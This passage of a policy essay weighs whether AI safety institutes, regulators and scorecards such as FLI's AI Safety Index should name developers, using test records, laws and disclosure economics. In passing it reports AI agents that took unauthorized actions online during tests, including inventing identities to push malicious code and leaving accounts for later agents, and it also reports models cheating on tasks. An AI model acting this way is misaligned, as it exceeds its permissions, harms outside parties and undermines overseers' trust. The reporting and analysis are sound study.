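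AISI also published how many runs each model had, which makes the named comparison fairer. Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. The actions occurred in ten runs, nine by Mythos 5 (21% of its runs) and one by GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are still an imperfect comparison because the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some agents had also received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

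In September AISI went further and named a model in a headline about its misbehavior. It reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Comparing models from the same company avoids some of the difficulty of comparing companies, and OpenAI's customers still learn that the newer model behaved worse in this respect.

### The reasons on record

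AISI has not said why it is moving toward naming developers. It said it was disclosing the July incident openly so that others could learn from it. But other testers could have learned most of the lessons, such as restricting internet access, without knowing whose models were involved.

The British government declines to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI tests or can access, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". The minister Kanishka Narayan gave this answer in January 2026, when a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. He added that AISI aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March he gave the same refusal when asked about AISI's assessment of xAI's model (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*,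 2026).

Commercial sensitivity is a reasonable ground for silence about an unannounced model, but a weaker one for a model already on sale. The refusal also makes the published record harder to interpret. If AISI publishes nothing about Grok, it may not have tested the model, it may have kept the results private, or xAI may have declined to take part. Readers can't tell which of these happened, and they reflect very differently on xAI.

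UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says the institute uses code names internally for security. Each main AI company has one, each pre-release test has another, and only staff who need the information can see it. This protects trade secrets during testing. It has no bearing on whether to publish the company's name once the model is public, and AISI published the named Sonnet results soon after describing this system.

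AISI tests models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It named the unreleased Sonnet, which it could not have tested without Anthropic, after hiding the names of five models that anyone could use. The candor claim would predict the opposite, with AISI withholding names where it depends on developers and giving them where it doesn't.

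The purpose of each publication predicts AISI's choice somewhat better. AISI usually names the model when it sets out to assess a particular one, and has been more likely to leave names out when describing the state of the industry. Exceptions such as the May 2026 trends and the unnamed model that cheated suggest that AISI has no fixed rule. Developers may also have agreed to some publications and objected to others, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

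### Joint tests and Chinese models

The world's AI safety institutes have tested models together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on one openly named model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says the purpose was to compare methods. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, more than five points below the American score. The institutes then compared their code and found differences in settings and in how they extracted the model's answers, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

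The institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for a reading test, and the same model scored 73.3% in Britain and 82.7% in the United States. If each institute had tested a different company's model, a difference caused by their methods could have looked like a difference between the companies' models. That is a good reason not to compare named developers until testers have agreed on a method. It doesn't apply to a pilot with only one model, because there is no rival to compare it with.

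In its third exercise, in July 2025, the network used six models, which it called A to F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the main focus was again method rather than results or capabilities. Users of these models might still have wanted some of the results. When the institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for fraud, Model A behaved safely about 57% of the time and Model B about 35%, each in its best language.

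Models E and F were open-source, so the institutes could test them without anyone's permission and would not have lost any cooperation they needed for the tests by naming them. The argument for leaving out the names is that the tests had limitations, including small samples and software faults that might have lowered the scores.

By then, anonymity had become a convention. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* anonymized three models "in accordance with our previous joint testing practices". Past practice alone doesn't justify anonymity. The paper did give more detail than the July exercise, describing each model as larger or smaller and as having open or closed weights. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights.) Buyers can learn something about each type of model, but not which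 product to avoid.

The joint exercises may have ended. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises, finds no later one, and notes that the United States did not take part in the third.

Governments have been more willing to name Chinese models. In July 2026 AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the American institute is now called, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. That month AISI also reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

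Open weights explain part of this, since a tester who can download a model doesn't risk losing access by naming it. Rivalry between states may also explain some of it. An American agency that reports a Chinese model's weaknesses doesn't upset a domestic company, and its government may welcome the result. These tests are therefore poor evidence that either institute would name an American developer that objected.

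### What California will publish

AISI decides case by case. California's SB 53 settles the question for reports of "critical safety incidents", which developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the relevant section. A report has to contain only four things:

- the date,
- the reasons the incident qualifies,
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and
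- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review what developers send and may review what the public sends.

The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. Without the exemption, a journalist could request a report and might learn that Cedar filed it. The exemption also covers reports from employees and the confidential assessments that large developers submit about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Within the state's emergency office, only staff with a specific need may see reports on internal use.

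The office or the attorney general may still pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Lawmakers who could pass a stricter law may therefore learn which developer had the incident, even though voters won't.

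Under the statute, the office's yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated information" must leave out anything that would compromise "the trade secrets or cybersecurity of a frontier developer" or "public safety, or the national security of the United States". It must also leave out anything that other laws prohibit from disclosure.

A developer's reputation isn't on that list. The name is removed because of the word "anonymized", and the section doesn't include the legislature's reason for removing it. Protecting trade secrets wouldn't normally require anonymity, because officials could say that Cedar had an incident without describing the technology. Since developers have to report incidents, the claim that anonymity encourages candor supports it here mainly as a way to get them to report borderline cases and give more than a short and plain statement.

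The section sets no minimum level of detail, so much depends on how the office interprets "aggregated". Suppose it reviews six incidents in a year, five of them from Cedar. Its report could give only the total, or it could add that four incidents involved internal use and three had the same technical cause. The added detail would help other developers see where to look for problems. Both versions would count as aggregated, and neither would reveal that one company accounted for five of the six incidents.

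California's law also lets the office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least about as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California, so if developers chose this option, the state's yearly report could omit incidents that the state never heard about.

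The section does not stop developers from publishing their own accounts, so officials' silence would mainly protect those that preferred to say nothing.

### New York, Brussels and the review panels

New York and the European Union also have developers report safety incidents to officials instead of directly to the public. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to tell the state about an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It also requires officials to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they receive. Under all three laws, the regulator knows which developer had the incident.

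MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs performance tests for AI, began naming the systems it tested as its method matured. Its trial safety benchmark of April 2024 left out the models' names, and MLCommons warned people not to use it to judge whether a system was safe. The full version that December, AILuminate, graded systems by name. This sequence is more coherent than AISI's because MLCommons named the systems when it was ready to vouch for the scores.

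Scientific panels have less to decide, since they mostly review what others have found. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and AISI coordinated the work on its first edition. The United Nations set up its own 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, also to assess existing research. Such panels can name a developer when their sources do. If they cite AISI's 2024 tests, they can say that the Green model complied with more harmful requests than the others, but not whose model it was. They also cannot assess results that a developer has never shown to anyone. If testers withhold a developer's name, the reviews that governments read will omit it too, unless the panel obtains the name itself.

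The reasons that testers and officials have given for their choices are thin:

| Body and publication | Source of evidence | Named or not | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, first results, May 2024 | Tests of models already in public use | Not named; colors | None |
| US and UK institutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Tests before release, with Anthropic's cooperation | Named | Named comparisons help to interpret the new model's results |
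| International network, pilot, November 2024 | Tests of one open model | Named | None for naming; the focus was method |
| International network, third exercise, July 2025 | Tests of open and closed models | Not named; Models A to F | None for anonymity; the focus was method |
| Singapore AISI, data leakage tests | Tests of open and closed models | Not named; size and openness given | Previous joint practice |
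| AISI, trends report, December 2025 | Two years of tests, before and after release | Not named in the overall trends | To show trends, not compare developers |
| AISI, incident report, 2026 | Investigation of its own test | Named | So that others can learn |
| California, yearly report from 2027 | Mandatory reports from developers, and reports from the public | Not named | None for anonymity; separate protection for trade secrets and security |

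## Have published scorecards changed what AI companies do?

Officials decide case by case whether to name developers, but nonprofit groups have been publishing named grades. The best known are in the AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. FLI has published four editions since December 2024. According to its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the index aims to make companies' practices comparable and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". After four editions, there is some evidence to test whether this works.

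### How a company gets a C+

The latest grades, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), draw on evidence that the institute's staff collected on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Most of the evidence was public, such as company reports, research papers, benchmark scores and news stories. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about matters it might not have published, such as its rules on whistleblowing.

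Seven reviewers, most of them professors, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked. FLI converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, and so on down to 0 for F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. In the first edition, for example, Anthropic's domain scores were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, which average 2.13, a C.

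FLI names the companies but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or judge whether a small change in score is meaningful. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, and the text of FLI's report still lists the grade as a C+.

The table combines the last two editions with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

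| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
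| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

No company has scored above a C+ overall. In July 2026 the three leading companies did best on information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+, and worst on existential safety, where the highest grade was a D+.

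### Did companies improve, or did the scoring change?

Six companies appear in every edition of FLI's scorecard. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then to 1.74, before falling to 1.63. The largest rise came when FLI changed its method most, so the modest overall gain may not be an effect of naming companies.

Between the first and second editions, FLI cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and rebuilt the transparency domain. Lobbying against safety laws, for which reviewers had criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, moved to the governance domain. Anthropic's transparency score then rose from 1.63 (D+) to an A-, which starts at 3.7, although the company hadn't answered the survey. That increase accounts for about two-thirds of Anthropic's overall rise. Google DeepMind went from a D to a B in the same domain, which added at least 0.31 points to its overall score. That score rose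 by only 0.21, so its average across the other five domains fell.

The last two editions are easier to compare, because FLI kept all 35 indicators and added two. Of the eight companies in both, seven scored lower in July 2026, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Some of the drop may be due to tougher marking, since both new indicators concern harm (major incidents and military use) and the panel had changed, with two reviewers leaving and one joining. Only four reviewers have served on all four panels.

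A company's grade can move a lot without much visible reason. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in late 2025 and then more than halved, though the company never published a safety framework during that time. In July 2025, FLI had admitted that its method was "rather Western-centric". By the next edition, FLI had added background on Chinese regulation and a reviewer from Beijing, which may explain some of the rise but not the later fall.

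### What companies did after they were graded

If naming AI developers changes what they do, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index should be a good place to look for the effect. FLI lists coverage of earlier editions in TIME, the Economist, the New York Times and many other outlets. New editions now come out about every six months, companies' scores differ widely, and FLI tells each company what to fix. Hibbard and colleagues thought similar features had made the Wisconsin hospital report effective.

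The clearest change is that more companies have answered the survey itself. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu gave substantial answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed FLI to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI answered the next survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the one after that, and Meta answered the one in 2026. A few months before Meta answered, Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, had described it as the only American company still declining to do so. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the response "shows that they care".

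Companies probably do care a little about the scorecard. But FLI also cut its survey from 85 questions to 34, and it rewards companies for answering. In 2024 it lowered the transparency grade of companies that didn't engage by one step, and participation in the survey has been an indicator ever since, so a company can raise its grade by completing the survey. FLI has also overstated the trend. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, its press release (Cumming, 2025), said that five companies had participated "for the first time", though three of the five had answered before.

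Whistleblowing policies are a more substantial test, because employees may need them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs in full, as OpenAI had. That autumn Anthropic said in its survey response that it planned to share more publicly, according to FLI's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). FLI credited Anthropic for the promise on December 2, and by December 18 Anthropic had published a policy. This is the best example of a company doing what FLI recommended in its index.

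Anthropic's publication of its policy is still weak evidence that the index was the reason. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes another possible cause. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, started a campaign for publication in July 2025, the same month as FLI's advice, and more than 35 people and groups had signed. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, five of the six companies it targeted had not published their policies at the launch. By December, four still had not. Anthropic's published policy also covers only breaches of the company's own safety framework, and its policies on other misconduct remain unpublished.

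OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, two months before FLI's first grades, after the press revealed that the company had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticize it. A specific scandal may therefore have had more effect than a general grade. The Information also reports that one company, which it does not name, resisted AIWI's campaign by sending the group a cease-and-desist letter.

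A fairer test than picking out successes is to take the advice FLI gave in July 2025 and see what had happened a year later. These are the items that outsiders can check most easily:

| FLI's advice in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish the full whistleblowing policy | Published in part |
| Google DeepMind: the same | Full policy not published, though the company shared some details |
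| Meta: the same | Full policy not published, though the company shared some details |
| xAI: the same | Not published |
| xAI: bring the draft safety framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's | Published, but still well below them |
| Zhipu: publish the safety framework it had promised | Not published |
| DeepSeek: develop and publish a safety framework | Not published |
| Every company: publish a first plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans | Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leaders |

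FLI had described its recommendations as achievable "with relatively modest effort", but a year later no company had fully carried out any of them. The steps companies did take were cheap. Publishing an existing policy takes a lawyer's time, whereas running more safety tests costs money and may delay a release.

Companies have gone backward on human uplift trials, expensive experiments that measure how much a model helps people to do harm. In 2024 FLI recorded such trials at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In mid-2025 the reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to have run one on whether its leading model would help bioterrorists. A year later FLI found that none of the nine companies had run any for the leading models it assessed. Companies may have run them on other models, but tracking the trials in every edition of the scorecard evidently didn't keep the practice going.

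### The promise to pause

The most serious evidence against the index concerns a promise that could make a company fall behind its competitors. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, companies pledged to write safety frameworks with conditions for pausing development if they couldn't manage the risks. All six companies in the first index had signed.

The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to stop with a promise to consider stopping, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if a rival behaves differently. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

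The grades barely reflected this. In that edition, Anthropic's mark for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers had other reasons to give credit. For example, Anthropic had promised outside audits, and Meta had described its risks in more detail. But a company that cared only about its grade would have learned that it could drop its most demanding promise and make up for it with better documentation. If FLI wants its grades to discourage such retreats, it could cap the framework mark of any company that withdraws a commitment.

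The new wording also suggests that competitive pressure works against the index. Companies made their pledges conditional on what competitors do, as you would expect if they feared falling behind a rival more than getting a bad grade. Without the index they might have retreated further, or less openly, but there is no evidence of this in the record.

xAI's record is worse still. In the first survey it was unusually frank. Asked about its internal audit team, the company's respondent wrote only that he himself would "look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening". He also said that xAI would soon write up whistleblower protections, that a safety framework was coming and that interviews for a safety team were starting. Of those promises, the framework did appear, in August 2025, and FLI listed it as progress. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating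 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that the draft had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities and that the final version left them out. A month earlier xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking.

By July 2026, xAI had stopped answering FLI's survey, and the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Some of the latest drop in its score comes from not answering, since its information sharing grade fell from C to D, but its governance grade also fell from D to F. After four published overall grades, none above a D, xAI scored lower than it had in 2024, so the grades had not made it safer by FLI's own measure.

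### Three other scorecards

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks, a narrower subject than FLI's. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% on one it partly addressed, and 100% on one it fulfilled to the highest standard. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

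For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published the text they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. These details are much more useful to a company than a grade like C+, because they show what the company could add. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it matched the best commitment any company had already made on each criterion.

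This method can only measure promises, though. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might make strong commitments to improve its reputation and then not keep them. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. California's SB 53, by contrast, gives a large developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because the company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The frameworks contain many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".

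The scorecards also disagree. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI has Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, another project that grades companies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The results differ because the projects count different things, since Google DeepMind publishes more safety research and Meta's framework contains firmer commitments. A company near the middle can therefore quote whichever scorecard ranks it higher. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third. The researchers disclose this, but it would have been better for someone else to score G42.

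Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023 and May 2024, grades developers on how much they disclose about their models. It is also narrower than FLI's index, because a developer can be open about a dangerous model. FLI used the 2024 edition as one of the 42 indicators in its own 2024 index, then dropped it. In July 2025, FLI also took its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI. When several scorecards rate the same company poorly, the ratings may therefore rest on the same evidence.

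Gray Swan, a company whose tests of how well models resist attack contributed to FLI's first two editions, has since launched a tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. It resembles the invented institute's test of Cedar more than the other scorecards do, because it measures models' behavior. A developer can't improve its position by publishing a policy, though it could train its models to behave well on these particular tasks. The tracker is too new to have changed anything yet. If the worst models' successors cheat less both on the tracker and in unpublished tests, that will be some evidence of an effect.

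### What the companies say, and what the graders answer

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes open models. It argued that because anyone can download its models, customers can build in whatever safety controls they need and outsiders can inspect the result. FLI's reviewers had responded to a similar argument in 2024, when they criticized Meta for releasing its models' weights because malicious users can then remove the safeguards. Some reviewers also accepted that openness might prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. Mistral has a fair case on openness, but that doesn't explain its F. The company hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, didn't answer the survey and did poorly on safety benchmarks. It could have published the framework and answered the survey without closing its models.

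Axios raises a second objection, that the graders aren't neutral. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and FLI campaigns for regulation of the companies it grades. In 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a pause in training large models, which TIME says drew 30,000 signatures. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, for which FLI gathered signatures. A company that disagrees with FLI's politics can lose marks for that alone. The effect should be small, since this is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, or about a sixtieth of the total if reviewers weight the domains and indicators equally. Still, FLI would be wise to drop it, because it gives companies an easy excuse to dismiss the other 36.

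FLI replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw so that others can check it.

Companies could also object that they do more than they disclose. FLI concedes that it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one, and the survey is partly meant to solve this. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, chose practices that they think a company should document publicly, so in their view a company that doesn't disclose good work deserves the low score.

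### How anyone could tell cause from coincidence

New laws are the main alternative explanation for any improvement. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed rules on advanced AI, and FLI itself says that companies published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. Companies also faced lawsuits over suicides, and Tegmark told Kulp that such harms had raised the stakes. At Meta, the reviewers noticed a change of attitude after the company reshuffled its leadership. This could explain Meta's higher grade and first survey response even if the index had no influence.

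FLI's grades can't be the only reason companies published safety frameworks, because many had planned to do so before FLI graded anyone. In September 2024, three months before the first grades, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted 13 more companies that intended to publish frameworks by February 2025. Meta and xAI may have been responding to their grades when they published frameworks, since both had received an F for safety frameworks in December, but the earlier plans make that harder to establish.

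Companies that FLI didn't grade provide a rough comparison. When the first index came out, three of the graded companies, Meta, xAI and Zhipu, had promised a framework but not published one. Two of them have since done so. Stelling and colleagues list twelve other companies that had made the same promise and that FLI wasn't grading at the time, and seven of those published. The two rates are about the same, given such small numbers, and some of the seven may have published before the first index. This comparison doesn't suggest that getting an F made companies more likely to publish than the promise and the deadline already had.

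A proper test would resemble the Wisconsin experiment but with better randomization. Nine companies are too few to divide into groups, so FLI could divide its recommendations instead. Suppose it wrote six for each company, 54 in total, then randomly chose half to publish and sent the rest privately. A year later, an independent checker who didn't know which had been published would count how many the companies had followed. If they had followed 12 of the 27 published recommendations and 5 of the 27 private ones, the gap would be 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 50. That would be some evidence that publishing recommendations makes companies more likely to follow them. The evidence would be weaker than it looks, because one cooperative company could account for much of the difference. Repeating the test over several rounds would help.

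FLI would have to withhold half of its criticisms for a year, so it should leave anything urgent out of the test. Companies could supply evidence more easily. If the index affects internal discussions, as Tegmark says, then some company has a dated memo proposing a safety measure because of a grade, and it could publish that memo to get credit for taking the index seriously.

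## Would developers stop cooperating if they were named?

The Future of Life Institute can grade a company that ignores its survey, because most of the evidence it uses is public. But a tester needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, or a released one with its filters off. If a developer refuses permission because the tester named it in an earlier report, the public could learn less.

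### What a tester can lose

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, complained that AISI depended on companies' consent and couldn't stop them from releasing an unsafe model, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Evaluators had told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current tests are better suited to companies than to regulators or the public.

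A developer can also limit a test without refusing it. UK AISI says its most thorough tests can take several weeks, so a developer can rule them out by handing over a model five days before release. But a developer that withdraws loses AISI's feedback on attacks, which helps developers improve their safeguards.

There is little evidence on whether naming makes developers withdraw. By May 2024, Politico had reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access they had agreed to. AISI hadn't published any results at that point, so the companies weren't reacting to a named finding, though the prospect of publicity might have put them off.

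Anthropic's record suggests that a developer can tolerate being named. AISI and its American counterpart reported in 2024 that known jailbreaks mostly worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a year later Anthropic still let AISI test an unreleased model. On August 4, 2026, AISI issued a harsher finding that named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over their unauthorized actions on the internet. According to KRDO, in the most serious incident an agent invented several identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. Four weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged AISI's finding in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and said it was analyzing the incident in depth.

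This is weak evidence about other developers, since Anthropic may mind publicity less than its rivals. A developer that minds more could refuse access before AISI has anything to publish. If AISI now gets fewer unreleased models, it will also be hard to attribute the drop to naming, because the White House has asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back for unrelated reasons.

### Who controls what gets published

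Contracts between testers and developers are mostly private, but a few of their terms are known. In September 2026 Anthropic described an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate how Claude models had broken into outside systems. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may tell it confidential information. These terms are generous, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but the agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides have to agree to any extension.

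METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed a more restrictive term, which required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve the report before publication. The report named OpenAI and its model, so a developer's right of approval doesn't have to lead to anonymity. But readers can't tell whether METR would have written the same report without that requirement.

For decades, software companies have used contracts to control the publication of test results. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then forbade its customers to publish test results without its permission. Other database companies adopted similar terms, which became known as DeWitt clauses. Researchers who wanted to publish comparisons began using names like "System A" for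 the products, much as AISI later used colors.

A DeWitt clause can restrict testers even more than the need for access does. AISI could have bought access to the five chatbots it tested in 2024 and named them all, but a DeWitt clause binds even customers who have paid for the database. Courts don't always accept such terms. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, a security software company, from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish test results or reviews.

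Some companies have dropped these clauses voluntarily. Databricks, which sells data software, did so in 2021, shortly after announcing a record result on an industry speed test. A company that expects to win a comparison has good reason to allow it.

### Why silence can give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that companies may reveal even bad news if buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose three firms sell products worth 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know the three values, but not which firm's product has which. Each firm can prove its product's value for free or say nothing, but it can't lie.

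1. If all three firms are silent, buyers assume that each product is worth the average, 60. The firm with the 90 product gains 30 by speaking, so it speaks.
2. Buyers now know that the two silent firms' products average 45. The firm with the 60 product gains 15 by speaking, so it speaks too.
3. Only one firm is still silent, and buyers know that its product is worth 30.

Economists call this unraveling. If it happened in AI, testers could name developers without much fear of refusals. Damson would agree to a named test because its model does well, and Alder, Birch and Elm would follow so that nobody assumed they were the worst. Cedar could still refuse, but a bank would then learn almost as much from "Cedar declined" as from the 40 exits.

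However, the result depends on strong assumptions, including that speaking costs nothing. If it costs each firm 20, the 90 firm still speaks, because it would be left with 70, more than the 60 it would get by staying silent. The 60 firm would be left with only 40, so it stays silent and buyers assume 45. Buyers then can't tell the 60 firm from the 30 firm. If speaking costs more than 30, even the best firm stays silent. For a developer, these costs might include a lawsuit that uses its own report as evidence, or the loss of a trade secret.

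The theory also assumes that buyers notice who is silent. If half of them don't, and still assume that any silent firm's product is worth 60, the 30 firm is valued at 45 on average when it stays silent, so it does better by not speaking. Inattention also makes small costs of speaking matter more. If speaking costs 10, the 60 firm would speak if all buyers were attentive, because it would get 50 by speaking and 45 by staying silent. With half of the buyers inattentive, it would get 52.5 by staying silent, so it doesn't speak either. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index didn't answer its survey, although the institute reports who answers, so they evidently don't expect silence to hurt them much.

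Another problem is that firms may be silent for innocent reasons. Suppose that half the time, a firm can't speak for reasons unrelated to its product. The 90 and 60 firms speak whenever they can, but a silent firm might now be one of them. Buyers should therefore value a silent firm's product at 52.5, which lets the 30 firm hide among firms that had no choice. AI developers have many innocent reasons for silence. An affected company may ask for secrecy, or a government may ask a developer not to share a model. A developer may also not know that it has anything to report, as was the case with Anthropic for months.

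Finally, a developer's account of an incident is rarely the kind of proof the theory assumes. A developer can honestly describe what happened and still interpret it too favorably.

### Eighty reports or thirty

If developers often do better by refusing or staying silent, whoever publishes findings has to weigh the reports lost by naming developers against the pressure that naming adds. Suppose developers would send the institute 80 reports a year if it withheld their names, but only 30 if it published them. Each report is worth *a* to other developers and testers, who can learn from it and use it. Naming adds *b* to the value of each report that still arrives, by putting pressure on the developer concerned.

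- With names withheld, the reports are worth 80*a*.
- With names published, they are worth 30(*a* + *b*).

Naming is better if 30*b* is greater than 50*a*, which means the pressure from a named report must do more than 5/3 times as much good as the lesson in it. If naming only halved the number of reports, as loss of confidentiality seems to have done in Denmark, the pressure would only have to do more good than the lesson.

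The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | Reports if names are withheld | Reports if names are published | Naming wins if *b* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports are equally useful | 80 | 30 | 1.67*a* |
| The 50 lost reports are worth twice as much as the others | 80 | 30 | 3.33*a* |
| The 50 lost reports are mostly repeats, worth a fifth as much | 80 | 30 | 0.33*a* |
| The law requires reports, and developers describe incidents fully | 80 | 75 | 0.07*a* |
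| The law requires reports, but named ones are vague and teach 60% as much | 80 | 75 | 0.47*a* |

I expect developers would stop sharing their most embarrassing reports first. These may also be the most useful, which favors withholding names. But developers that share a supplier may all report the same fault, and the fourth report adds much less than the first.

A legal duty to report makes the biggest difference. If it works, naming developers loses only a few reports, so naming is worthwhile even if it puts only a little pressure on them. But the law can more easily make a developer file a report than write a good one, so the last row is probably more realistic than the row above it. A developer might also ignore the duty if it thinks nobody will find out.

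A testing institute that names a developer could lose all its access to that developer's models at once. Suppose a named finding about Cedar is worth 15 to the institute and a year's access to Cedar's unreleased models is worth 10. If Cedar would respond by withdrawing access for two years, the institute would lose 20, so it should publish the name unless it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 75%. If Cedar would withdraw for good, a much smaller chance would be enough to deter the institute from naming it.

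Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for AI. The arithmetic can only show which numbers the argument depends on.

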